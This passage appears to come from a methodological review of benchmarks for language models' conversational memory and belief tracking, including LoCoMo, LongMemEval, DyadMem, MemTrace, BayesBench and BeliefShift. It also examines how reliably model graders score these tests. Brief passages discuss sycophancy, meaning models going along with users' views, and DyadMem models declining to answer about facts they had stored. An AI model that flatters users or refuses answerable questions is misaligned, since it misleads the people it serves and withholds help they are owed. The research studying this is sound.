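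Failure to recognise an answer is also weak evidence that a model cannot produce it. When given the first letter, the models produced 49% of the English words they could neither name nor recognise, compared with 63% of those they recognised. A model that fails a question in both formats may therefore still answer it with the right prompt.

The extra attempts are an important control, because a model that fails 21 times will sometimes succeed in the next 20 by luck. Compared with extra attempts alone, giving the letter raised the success rate by about 50 points in English and 30 in Chinese. The English gain was also about 50 points on definitions that human annotators confirmed had a single answer, which suggests that the letter did more than narrow down several acceptable words.

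It is less clear whether the letter helps the model retrieve a particular word or narrows a search through all the words that fit the definition. Xia and colleagues also gave the models the first letters of decoys. In English, the models produced the decoys 14% to 21% of the time, compared with 53% to 73% for the correct words. Even when both fitted the definition equally well, the correct word had an advantage of about 29 points in English, though that comparison covered only 44 definitions, and no clear advantage in Chinese. Xia and colleagues accept that these results don't rule out a search.

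Asking a model whether it knows the word can't replace these tests. When models were given the option to report that a word was on the tip of their tongue, they did so about equally often whether or not they could recognise the word they had failed to write.

The hint rarely worked outside vocabulary. On a set of world capitals, chemical elements and two-digit multiplications, it brought out only 2.0% of the answers that models had recognised but not written. Sok and colleagues found a much larger effect on trivia, but they placed a whole token in the reply and counted an error after one attempt instead of 21, so the results don't directly contradict each other. The multiplications may also partly explain the low figure, because a model has to work out a product, and knowing that it begins with 3 helps little.

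### From stored answers to inferred beliefs

A model that writes a wrong answer may still have the right information. It may have ranked the right answer third, or included it in an explanation that the grader rejected. A model can also choose correctly without being able to use what it has. Choices-only tests show that the options alone can give an answer away, and even a model that does recognise the right answer is of little use to someone who asks for a restaurant without supplying a list of cities. Recognition doesn't always hold up better than writing, either. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse on HOPTOM when it was given options.

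It is less certain that belief tracking fails in the same way. Apart from the pruning study, these experiments test facts and words that a model may have stored during training. "Unilateralism" was probably in the weights before the test. The belief that the woman with no curtains now lives in York isn't stored until the model connects her complaint with her address, so the model has to work it out, as it would the product of two numbers. A model that writes Leeds may have ranked York below it, or may never have drawn the conclusion. Even the pruning study doesn't settle this, because its answers normally appear in the passage and no later sentence implicitly overrides an earlier one.

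The recovery tests would also be too easy. Only two cities matter in her conversation, so the hint "it begins with Y" rules out Leeds and leaves little to infer. Repeated sampling has a similar problem. If a model writes York with probability *q* on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in ten is

1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰

If passing requires writing York at least once in ten attempts, a model that chose between Leeds and York with equal probability would pass 99.9% of the time, and one that wrote York on only a tenth of its attempts would pass 65% of the time. A tester would have to count how often each city appears instead.

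PrefEval's reminder is a better template for a hint because it didn't reveal the user's preference. However, the preferences it helped with had never changed.

To show that a belief update was present but demoted, a tester could use a contrast set in which both conversations mention York equally often. In one, the woman complains about the curtains in her flat there. In the other, she complains about the curtains in a York hotel and still lives in Leeds. The tester would ask where she lives, without options, and record how probable the model makes each city as the start of its answer:

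*r* = P(York)/P(Leeds)

If *r* is clearly higher in the first conversation, the model has used the evidence that she moved, even if Leeds remains more probable and greedy decoding still outputs it. If *r* is the same in both conversations, the model has treated York only as a word in the text, and picking it from a list would not show that the model had updated. The test would need many such pairs, with different cities and wording, because a single phrase could shift the probabilities for other reasons.

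A higher *r* still wouldn't show that York had replaced Leeds, since a model might accept both cities, as Davidson and colleagues' retrained models accepted both cures. The tester should therefore ask whether she lives in Leeds and whether she lives in York, each in a fresh copy of the conversation. Finally, the tester should ask the model to recommend a restaurant, without hinting that her address matters. A pruned or fine-tuned version would need all of these tests again, since its multiple-choice score could stay almost the same while its recommendations went back to Leeds.

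## LoCoMo and other free-response memory tests

Many benchmarks of long-term conversational memory score a model's written answers to questions about past chats. Because the prompt lists no options, the model can't work backwards from them. But each answer has to be graded, and different grading methods can give very different results. A wrong final answer also doesn't show whether the system failed to store a fact, find it, update it or express it.

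### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

LoCoMo, introduced in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024), tests memory of long conversations between two people. The researchers gave language-model agents invented personalities and timelines of life events. The agents chatted over many sessions, and human annotators checked and edited the conversations. In the published version, conversations average about 600 turns and 16,000 tokens, roughly a tenth as long as STALE's histories.

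The released LoCoMo set has 1,986 questions, but researchers often leave out the 446 adversarial ones, as *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) did. The other 1,540 fall into four types. Single-hop questions need one fact, multi-hop questions combine several, and temporal questions concern dates and order. Open-domain questions include ones about a speaker's personality and long-term habits.

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is closer to belief tracking. It has 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant, with about 115,000 tokens of history per question in the shorter version and 1.5 million in the longer one. The user reveals many facts indirectly. For example, she might ask for help with car insurance instead of announcing that she bought a car last month. Knowledge-update questions ask about facts that have changed, which Wu and colleagues say LoCoMo does not test. If the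 user were the woman with no curtains, "Where does she live now?" would be a knowledge-update question.

*ConvoMem Benchmark* (Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong, 2025) criticises both LongMemEval and LoCoMo. LongMemEval has only 30 preference questions, which gives a margin of error of about ±18 points. It also takes some of its unrelated chats from other datasets, so the chats containing the evidence may stand out by their style. For LoCoMo, the paper cites a result in which simple file operations scored 74%, matching or beating sophisticated memory systems.

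### One answer, three scores

Suppose the reference answer to "Where does she live now?" is "York", and a model writes "She moved from Leeds to York in June". This is correct, but exact match gives it zero because it differs from the reference. Token F1, the word-overlap score from the first section, gives partial credit. If the answer has *a* words, the reference has *b*, and they share *m*, the formula is

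F1 = 2*m*/(*a* + *b*)

Here *m* = 1, *a* = 8 and *b* = 1, so F1 is 2/9, or 0.22. A model grader would almost certainly mark the answer correct.

| Written answer | Exact match | Token F1 | Likely verdict of a model grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| York | 1 | 1.00 | Pass |
| She moved from Leeds to York in June | 0 | 0.22 | Pass |
| Leeds or York | 0 | 0.50 | Depends on the instructions |
| Leeds | 0 | 0.00 | Fail |

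Token F1 scores "Leeds or York" higher than the full correct answer only because it is shorter. LongMemEval uses a model grader. For knowledge updates, the grader is instructed to accept an answer that includes earlier information, provided that the updated answer is the required one. This correctly passes the sentence about moving in June, but a grader that applied the instruction literally might also pass "Leeds or York".

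### Scores that disagree about the same answers

In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) scored one set of LoCoMo answers with both token F1 and a model grader. The answers came from Nous, Singh's memory system, which stores a probability for each possible value of a fact about a person. Singh also measured context recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear anywhere in the text Nous retrieved.

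| Question type | Questions | Context recall | Token F1 | Passed by the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 841 | 86.1% | 44.7 | 63.5% |
| Multi-hop | 282 | 75.4% | 23.5 | 55.3% |
| Temporal | 321 | 61.8% | 51.1 | 58.6% |
| Open-domain | 96 | 47.5% | 10.5 | 62.5% |

The grader's score is 27.5 points higher than F1 on average across the four types. An earlier version of the paper labelled the grader's scores as F1, which would have put Nous ahead of a rival system, A-MEM, on every type. Each system leads on two types when their actual F1 scores are compared.

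The open-domain row looks the most suspicious. Singh concludes that the grader credited answers that the retrieved text never supported. That may well be true, but context recall can't establish it because it only counts matching words. If the reference says that someone is "outgoing" and the retrieved text describes her parties, the text supports the answer without containing the word. Token F1 has the same weakness, so its low score doesn't independently confirm that the answers were wrong.

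A second task gives better evidence against the grader. The grader sorted the same answers into correct ones and three kinds of failure, and labeled only 40 of the 96 open-domain answers correct. It had passed 60 of them when asked only whether each was correct, so it labeled at least 20 answers as failures that it had previously passed.

On single-hop questions, the retrieved text usually contained the right words, but the answers matched the reference much less well. Some of this gap is only due to wording, since the grader passed many answers that got little credit from F1. The rest seems to arise mostly after retrieval. The grader attributed 3% of single-hop answers to missing evidence, while Nous answered wrongly despite having relevant text on 15% and declined to answer on another 18%. But the right words can also come from the wrong sentence. If the question is where someone lives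 and the answer is York, a remark about a hotel in York would count towards context recall.

### When the latest value is good enough

Singh then replaced Nous's probability updates with a much simpler rule that keeps the latest value. The simpler rule did about as well on 385 questions about three LoCoMo conversations. The grader's score rose from 69.6 to 72.5, and token F1 fell from 36.8 to 36.3.

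The formula that Nous uses makes this less surprising. Suppose it gives York a probability *q* of being the woman's home and Leeds the rest, and then reads a statement that she lives in York. If the statement has reliability *r*, the new probability of York is

*q*′ = *rq*/[*rq* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)]

With *r* = 0.99, a single statement raises the probability of York from 5% to 84%, so Nous in effect follows the latest statement. With *r* = 0.6, the probability rises only to about 7%. The original system gave every statement the same reliability, whether it was firm or vague. LoCoMo seldom contains contradictory statements of differing reliability, so a high score on it is weak evidence that a system can update beliefs.

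Singh next had a language model estimate each statement's reliability from its wording, so that "maybe" counted for less than "confirmed". Singh tested this version on invented scenarios, 60 in all. It answered every question correctly in the four kinds of scenario that Singh considered realistic, where latest-value-wins averaged 67% and a language model that read all the statements averaged 90%. But Singh had written those four kinds so that confident statements tended to be true. In a fifth kind, where the false statements sounded confident, the new version got every question wrong and latest-value-wins got 42% right.

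The latest mention of a figure can also be misleading when it is hypothetical. Cheung, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *TrackMem*, built a LoCoMo-style benchmark from simulated conversations about investments. In one, Sarah raises the discount rate she uses to value a company to 8.25%, then says she would add another quarter of a point if a bond yield reached 4.3%. Her current rate is still 8.25%.

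### How far to trust a model grader

The same grader can give different verdicts on different runs. Cheung and colleagues report that their average scores vary by about two points. Their memory system, also called TrackMem, beat its strongest rival on the harder questions by 4.5 points with one answering model but by only 0.3 with another, and the smaller lead is well within that variation. Singh used a different grader, but similar variation could explain much of the 2.8-point gain from latest-value-wins.

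Graders also tend to be lenient. *MemLens* (2026), a test of memory for images and text, compared a model grader with fixed rules on 12,234 items whose answers were simple enough to check by rule. The grader accepted a wrong answer on 5.4% of items and rejected a right one on 1.0%, though the top of the ranking was the same under both methods. *REMem* (2026) had people check 100 LoCoMo answers and found a similar imbalance. The grader had wrongly accepted five answers with incomplete lists or errors about time, and wrongly rejected two valid paraphrases. The grader's scores still correlated much better with human verdicts (0.83) than token F1 did (0.55).

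Some graders are worse. Singh cites an audit in which Penfield Labs found that a grader used for some published LoCoMo scores accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers. It also found errors in about 6.4% of LoCoMo's reference answers.

In most published checks, graders agree with people more than 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues report over 97% for LongMemEval, *EvalMem* (2026) reports 96.7% on 120 answers from three memory tests, and *AMA-Bench* (2026) reports 92.7% on 300 answers about the past actions of AI agents. But many of the checks are small. *EverMemOS* (2026) used only 25 answers each from LoCoMo and LongMemEval. Its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement like Scott's π, was 0.89 for LoCoMo, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 1.

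*DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found lower agreement in a far larger check. Its grader agreed with people on 86.5% of 5,935 answers, with a kappa of 0.71. The grader wrongly passed 403 answers and wrongly failed 397, so its average score was nearly the same as the human one. But people judged 18% of the answers it passed to be wrong. Such a grader is fine for comparing averages and much less suitable for a paired design, where each wrong verdict can create a false recognition-only or generation-only item.

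There is less evidence about how reliably graders mark answers that involve a belief update. Wu and colleagues' grader agreed with people on all 60 knowledge-update answers they checked, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 5%. In *MemTrace* (2026), Long, Chen and colleagues had two model graders mark 200 answers. On facts that had changed, the graders agreed on all 22 answers giving the current value but disagreed on 6 of the 24 describing how the fact had changed. A description of a change contains several values and their order, so a partly correct one is probably harder to mark.

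Agreement between model graders also seems to depend on the benchmark. *Harness the Memory* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.89 on LongMemEval but 0.68 on LoCoMo.

### Supplying the evidence

On LongMemEval, GPT-4o answered 60.6% of questions correctly when given the full 115,000-token history and 87.0% when given only the chats containing the evidence. Taking notes before answering raised the second figure to 92.4%. So most of its errors with the full history disappeared once it no longer had to find the evidence. In HorizonBench's matched-evidence test, by contrast, shortening the history didn't help.

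MemTrace tests the same fact with several questions. For a user's job, the questions might cover the current role, an earlier role and how the role has changed over time. Long and colleagues call the last kind a trajectory question. The benchmark covers 835 facts and false or missing details about 20 simulated users, with tests at eight points as the users' histories grow.

Scores differed widely across the three questions. At the last two checkpoints, the retrieval system HippoRAG-v2 scored 45.4% on current values, 50.9% on earlier ones and 13.4% on trajectories. Qwen3.5-35B, which read the whole history, fell from 49.0% on trajectories at the first two checkpoints to 6.7% at the last two. By the end, most of the 13 systems did better on earlier values than on current ones, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found the reverse with multiple-choice questions. The comparison is loose, though, because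 more than half of MemTrace's true facts never change.

Long and colleagues then supplied the relevant evidence for 80 difficult trajectory questions, and accuracy rose from 16.9% to 82.5%. On the half that all 13 systems had failed, accuracy rose from zero to 85%, far more than the chance improvement likely on any second attempt. The questions were answerable, and the model could describe a change when it was given the relevant facts.

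To find out why the systems had failed, Long and colleagues ran a simple search for the evidence behind 300 questions. The search found the right session for 279 of them, but the original systems had answered 220 of those incorrectly. They conclude that systems fail to use evidence about ten times as often as they fail to reach it.

That conclusion is too strong for systems with their own memory stores. The search ran over the original sessions, so it shows that a simple search could find the evidence, but not that the tested system had stored or retrieved it. If a memory system discarded the message about the curtains, this method would still count its wrong answer as a failure to use the evidence. Long and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the imbalance depends on the search method.

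Cheung and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by checking what each system retrieved. They compared TrackMem with a plain search that returned the same number of messages. The plain search found 82% of the relevant messages and TrackMem found 80%, but on questions about revised figures, the same answering model scored 70.2% with the plain search and 86.5% with TrackMem. TrackMem stores the history of each figure and marks which value is current. The plain search usually returned the right message, but it also returned old values, plans and the other speaker's figures, with nothing to mark the current value.

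Giving a model only the relevant messages can also make a question harder. One of Cheung and colleagues' two answering models averaged 78.5% with the full conversation but 70.7% with only those messages, which lacked the surrounding dates and actions. A model that scores low when given only the evidence may therefore still be able to reason about it.

### DyadMem: good answers from incomplete memories

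DyadMem scores each stage of memory separately. In the capture stage, a model reads one session and writes down what is worth remembering. In the update stage, it receives a correct set of older memories and the correct new ones, and decides what to add and delete. In the recall stage, it picks the memories relevant to a question from a correct final set. Because each stage starts from correct inputs, an error in one doesn't affect the score for the next.

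Tao and colleagues also had the models answer 61,210 questions twice, once from the correct memories and once from memories the models had captured, updated and recalled themselves. In the table, the capture and recall columns show how much of the correct material a model found, while the update score also penalises wrong changes. All values are percentages.

| | Capture | Update | Recall | Answers from correct memories | Answers from own memories | Declined to answer |
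|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 18.6 | 31.7 | 62.1 | 95.0 | 74.9 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.3 | 28.0 | 58.9 | 85.2 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.8 | 16.4 | 51.6 | 91.3 | 38.1 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.4 | 12.9 | 32.1 | 88.3 | 43.6 | 16.2 |

Of the 20 models tested, Kimi K3 gave the most correct answers from its own memories, even though it captured less than a fifth of the information it should have stored. The retrieved memories supported about 92% of its correct answers, so lucky or unsupported answers explain little of this result. The questions may concentrate on the more important memories, several entries may contain the same information, or the automatic matching may have missed some good entries. Whatever the reason, the final score is a poor measure of how complete a memory store is, and the capture score seems to underestimate how useful the store is.

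The update results are more worrying. Even with correct inputs, about 84% of the deletions proposed by open-weight models were wrong, compared with 78% for proprietary models. If a woman moves from Leeds to York and the model deletes York instead of Leeds, it will give the wrong city from then on, but the mistake will affect the final score only if the test includes a question about her address.

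Gemini 3.1 Pro captured more than Kimi K3 but scored much lower on the final questions, largely because it declined to answer many of them. The gap was much smaller on the questions they attempted, where Kimi was right about 82% of the time and Gemini about 73%. Similarly, Qwen3-4B beat Qwen3.5-9B on the final score but was worse at every earlier stage. Qwen3-4B answered far more often, and its memories didn't support 27% of the answers that the grader accepted.

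All of DyadMem's questions have answers in the original conversations, but a model that didn't store the relevant fact is right to decline to answer. A high rate of declined answers can therefore come from poor storage or from too much caution about facts the model did store.

MemTrace separates these more directly by changing only the model that writes the answer. With GPT-4o-mini as the writer, the memory system Mem0 corrected the false premise in only 14.6% of the questions that contained one, mostly because it declined to answer. With Gemini 3 Flash, it corrected 59.8%, so the stored memories evidently contained enough information to correct many of the premises that GPT-4o-mini did not. But the same switch lowered HippoRAG-v2's score from 80.2% to 69.9%.

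### Finding the step that failed

If a memory system tells the woman with no curtains that she lives in Leeds, a tester could combine these methods to find out what went wrong.

| Check | Result | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Search the memory store for the June message | It isn't there | Storage |
| Inspect the text that the system retrieved | The message is in the store but not in this text | Retrieval |
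| Give the same text to another model | The other model answers York | Reading or expression by the first model |
| Supply only the March and June messages | The system now answers York | Finding or selecting the evidence |
| Add a sentence saying that she has moved | The system answers York only now | Inferring the belief update |

The first check works only if the system keeps a store that people can read. Wu and colleagues' annotators could read ChatGPT's memory in 2024. It generally recorded facts soon after the user mentioned them, but often altered them later when it compressed its notes. A model that reads the whole conversation has no such store, so the tester can't separate storage from retrieval this way.

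Updating is harder to isolate because it can happen at two times. A memory system may replace Leeds with York when it writes its notes, or keep both and choose between them when it answers. DyadMem's update score covers only changes made to the notes. TrackMem's comparison with plain search shows that the choice at answer time also matters, since having the newer figure in the retrieved text was often not enough to get the answer right.

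Neither answer format distinguishes a model that never inferred the move from one that inferred it but still chose the address she stated outright. Adding a sentence that states the move doesn't fully solve this, because it removes the need to infer the move and also makes York more prominent.

A system can also answer "York" just by copying the last city in its notes. DyadMem's check for supporting memories would catch a lucky guess but could miss this shortcut, because the note about York would count as support even if the system had only copied the city from it.

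## BayesBench: asking for probabilities after each turn

A model that gives York a 55% chance of being the woman's home and one that gives it 99% would both answer "York" in most of the tests described so far. A third way of measuring belief distinguishes them by asking for probabilities. After each turn, the tester lists the possibilities, asks the model for the probability of each, and compares the answers with those given by Bayes' rule. *BASIL* (2025), a study of sycophancy (the tendency of models to go along with users' views), defines a model's "belief" as the probability it gives when asked, without assuming that this number matches anything inside the model.

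For two possibilities, Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the new evidence is if the first possibility is true than if the second is.

### Three turns and two cities

Suppose the woman said in March that she lived in Leeds, so the odds that she lives in York rather than Leeds start at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. She then mentions a new job in York, which is four times as likely if she lives there. Next she asks when York's bins go out, which is nine times as likely if she lives there. Finally she asks about the last train from York to Leeds, which is four times as likely if she lives in Leeds.

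| Probability of York | Likelihood ratio | Bayes' rule | Updates too small | Updates too large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| New job | 4 | 31% | 18% | 64% |
| Bins | 9 | 80% | 40% | 99% |
| Last train | 1/4 | 50% | 25% | 90% |

The model that updates too little takes the square root of each likelihood ratio, and the one that updates too much squares it. If the tester asked only for her city after the second turn, the model that updates too much would look as good as Bayes' rule. After the third turn the evidence is evenly balanced, but this model would still confidently recommend restaurants in York.

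These likelihood ratios are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for a question about bins. For a reliable standard, researchers usually need an artificial setting where they control how the evidence arises.

### Coins, films, quarrels and symptoms

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on four tasks.

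| Task | Evidence | What the model estimates | Bayesian reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time | The chance of heads on the next flip | Yes |
| Films | 50 ratings by one user, with titles hidden | Which of four types the user is, and her rating of another film | Yes |
| Social judgment | Posts about personal conflicts from Reddit, revealed in parts | Whether the poster was in the wrong | No |
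| Medical triage | Symptoms from patients who may exaggerate or play them down | How urgent the case is, and how the patient tends to report symptoms | No |

For the coin, the reference treats every possible bias as equally likely at first. After *h* heads in *t* flips, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

(*h* + 1)/(*t* + 2)

so six heads in eight flips gives 70%. For the films, the reference starts from how common each type is and multiplies by how likely that type was to give each rating. It has an advantage, because it uses each type's full spread of ratings while the models see only averages.

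BayesBench uses multiple-choice questions and measures the probability that the model assigns to each option letter, so the model doesn't write any numbers. The researchers rotate the options so that every outcome appears once under every letter, then average the results to reduce position bias. Because the outcomes are listed, the method tests recognition, but the probabilities give a finer score than marking each answer right or wrong.

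To compare a model's probabilities *p* with the reference *b*, Samanta and colleagues use the total variation distance:

*D* = ½ Σ |*pᵢ* − *bᵢ*|

After the second turn of the York example, this is 40 points for the model that updates too little and 19 for the one that updates too much. For single quantities, such as the chance of heads, BayesBench uses the absolute error.

In the coin task, the models' estimates usually moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished the coins more clearly. Smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while larger models' often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. The number of flips per message also affected accuracy. Qwen 2.5 3B had an average error of 26.4 points with one flip per message and 15.3 with ten, even though the prompt gave the running totals each time.

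Samanta and colleagues interpret the extreme probabilities as over-updating. But they prompt the model to predict the next flip, and the best prediction for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is always heads. A model with a perfect estimate of the coin's bias could therefore put nearly all its probability on heads. The film results may have the same problem.

| Average distance from the reference (points) | User's type | Rating of another film |
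|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

Larger models were generally better at identifying the type but worse at forecasting the rating. The paper concludes that inferring something about a user doesn't reliably lead to good predictions. That may be right, but some of the gap could come from how the models answer. If the reference gives the likeliest rating a probability of 40%, a model with the same probabilities would still be 60 points away from the reference if it always answered with its best guess. Asking the models to write out their probabilities would help show how much of the gap comes from this.

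Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) did ask for written probabilities in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, where models identify invented proteins from experimental results. Without reasoning, all five open models they tested gave answers far from Bayes' rule. With reasoning, the three newer ones came close to the exact answer in the simple version of the task. In a harder version, Gemini 2.5 Pro came close only when it could run code. BayesBench's models had to answer immediately, so their errors are weak evidence about what newer models can do when they reason.

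However, Filbry and colleagues' prompts supplied all the information needed to calculate the likelihoods. A complaint about curtains comes without that information, so the model has to judge how strongly it is evidence for York, which may be harder than the arithmetic.

### Writing the model's own inference into the prompt

BayesBench also tests whether models use what they infer. In the film task, the researchers ask for the rating from the history alone, then ask again after adding a sentence naming the type the model considered most likely. For the woman with no curtains, a tester would first ask where she lives. If the model favoured York, the tester would add "she most likely lives in York" before asking for a restaurant.

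The added sentence comes from the model's own answer. If it improves the prediction, the model could infer something useful but wasn't fully applying it, much as PrefEval's reminder got models to use preferences they already knew. In the film task, the gains were modest and uneven. In triage, the strongest models eventually gave the patient's true reporting style a probability of about 80%, but their errors about urgency stayed roughly flat as symptoms accumulated. Naming the style reduced those errors for several of the medium and large models.

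A gain doesn't prove that the model held the belief before anyone asked, because the model may have worked out the user's type only when the question listed the four candidates. To predict a rating with a single letter, the model has to identify the type and apply it in one step. The added sentence splits this into two steps.

The triage comparison is harder to interpret because, besides the label, the second prompt added a few sentences of the model's own reasoning about the patient and an instruction to look at the underlying symptoms, not how the patient framed them. Either addition could have reduced the errors without the label. A control with the reasoning and the instruction but no label would help, as would one with the wrong label. The lack of a gain is also ambiguous, since the model may already have been using its inference, or the inference may have been wrong.

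### Beliefs that the categories leave out

Samanta and colleagues warn that the probabilities can vary with the form of the question, and that named categories may not fully capture the belief a model expresses in free writing.

In one condition of the social judgment task, a second copy of the model played the poster in a neutral, apologetic or defensive style. The style made no clear difference to the final probability that the poster was in the wrong, but it affected the written replies. On the 14 posts where Reddit had blamed the poster, the models pushed back against apologetic posters' self-blame on 6% to 20% of turns, compared with at most 5% for the other styles. A tester who looked only at the probabilities would have missed this reassurance. It would also have been hard to extract a verdict from the replies alone, because the models almost never wrote one explicitly.

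Named categories give hints, as any list of options does, and they can also leave out the correct answer. If the only categories are Leeds and York, neither fits someone who works in York during the week and goes home to Leeds at weekends.

A single stated probability seems to represent some models' beliefs better than others'. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields, including kidney disease screening. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. The researchers then inferred one degree of belief per case from the answers. For the best models, a single written probability predicted the other answers over 90% as well as a belief inferred from all the remaining questions. It did much worse for weak models, whose decisions also changed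 more when the researchers presented the same choice as a bet.

This is good evidence that strong models' stated probabilities are related to their decisions. But each case presented all its evidence at once, so the study doesn't test updating over a conversation. *BeliefScope* (2026) recommends treating different response formats as separate measurements unless researchers have shown that they share a scale. For example, a ten-point rise in a written probability may not equal a ten-point rise in the probability a model assigns to an answer letter.

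### When asking changes the next answer

Suppose a tester asks after every message where the woman lives, and the model says "Leeds" in March. If that answer stays in the conversation, the model reads it as part of the evidence in June. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured this kind of effect in 22 open models. He planted "Yes" or "No" as a model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, then asked a different question about chess. Changing the planted word shifted the next answer in every model, although not always in the same direction.

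Models can also be less likely to change an answer when it stays visible. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), models that received advice changed their answers 17.2% of the time when their first answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden. A model that had already said "Leeds" might therefore need stronger evidence to switch to York. But if the question names York, that hint could make the switch more likely.

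Keeping earlier answers in the chat has the advantage of making the probabilities more consistent. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for probabilities of related events, which must obey rules such as adding up to 100%. In separate chats, the models usually broke these rules more than half the time. In a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. But a model that can see its last answer may be consistent because it is matching that answer. If the model can't see that answer, some of the change between turns may be noise that looks like updating.

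The usual solution is to ask the question in a copy of the conversation and then discard the copy. BayesBench does this in three of its tasks, so the answers can't affect later turns. In the film task, however, the model replies to each rating with its latest guess about the user's type, and these replies stay in the conversation, so an early wrong guess could influence later ones. Replacing the guesses with "Noted", as in the coin task, would show how much they matter.

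Asking a question may change the state it is meant to measure, even if the question is later discarded. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) trained probes to estimate four states, such as happiness and interest, from a model's internal activity. Asking a model to rate one of these states shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the user's ordinary next message. A question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as much. These states weren't beliefs about a user, so the size of the effect may be different for such beliefs.

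A tester can estimate how much asking alone changes the probability by repeating the question without new evidence. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses a similar control, replaying the same conversation without the user's objection. In the York example, any change in the probability after a neutral message would be a baseline for the change after the remark about curtains.

### BeliefShift and opinions over many sessions

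*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) measures how well models track a user's opinions on health, politics, personal values and products. It has 2,400 simulated histories of 10 to 50 sessions each. Human annotators scored the user's stance after every session on several scales from −1 to +1. The tested model estimates the same scores, either from the session alone or from the session and five earlier ones retrieved by search.

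Some sessions give the user new evidence that changes her opinion. For these, the revision score is the average of

1 − |*model's estimate* − *new stance*| / |*old stance* − *new stance*|

If a user moves from 0.6 to −0.2 on a treatment and the model estimates 0, the score is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. If the model stays at 0.6, it scores 0.

For sessions without new evidence, the drift score is one minus the cosine similarity between the change in the model's estimate and the change in the user's annotated stance. Cosine similarity is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A third score, evidence sensitivity, is the share of evidence sessions in which the model's estimate moves noticeably, minus the same share for sessions without evidence. Human graders also judge whether the model acknowledges contradictions between sessions.

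| With retrieved sessions | Revision | Drift (higher is meant to be better) | Evidence sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.61 | +0.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.79 | 0.74 | +0.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.81 | +0.63 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.70 | 0.69 | +0.39 |
| Mistral Large | 0.65 | 0.66 | +0.31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.62 | +0.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.57 | +0.19 |

Myakala and colleagues conclude that every model faces a trade-off between following real changes and resisting drift. Their table doesn't support this, since models that did better on one score generally did better on the other. GPT-4o is the main exception, and the drift formula might explain it. As published, the formula gives a perfect score whenever the user's stance stays the same, whatever the model does. If the user's stance moves slightly and the model follows it exactly, the model scores 0,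 so a low drift score can reflect accurate tracking.

The evidence sensitivity score is easier to interpret. All reported values are positive, including those for politics, so the models' estimates moved more often when there was new evidence. This contradicts the paper's claim that, in high-stakes areas, current models respond more to conversational pressure than to evidence.

BeliefShift has no separate score for agreement with the user. The tested models only read finished conversations, so they can't nudge users towards new opinions, although Myakala and colleagues describe them as doing so. The paper also treats drift as a sign of sycophancy, but a model whose estimate of the user moves without good reason has misread her. A model can also estimate her opinion accurately without agreeing with it.

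BayesBench's social judgment task comes closer to measuring agreement, because the model talks with the poster and gives its own verdict. The models gave a lower probability that the poster was in the wrong after a conversation than after reading the same facts as plain statements. Differences in the instructions complicate this comparison, because the models were asked to adopt a therapist-like manner in the conversation but to make a judgment when reading the plain statements. To detect nudging, a tester would need a simulated user whose opinion can change during a live conversation, and would need to measure that opinion separately from the model's own view and the model's estimate of the user's opinion.
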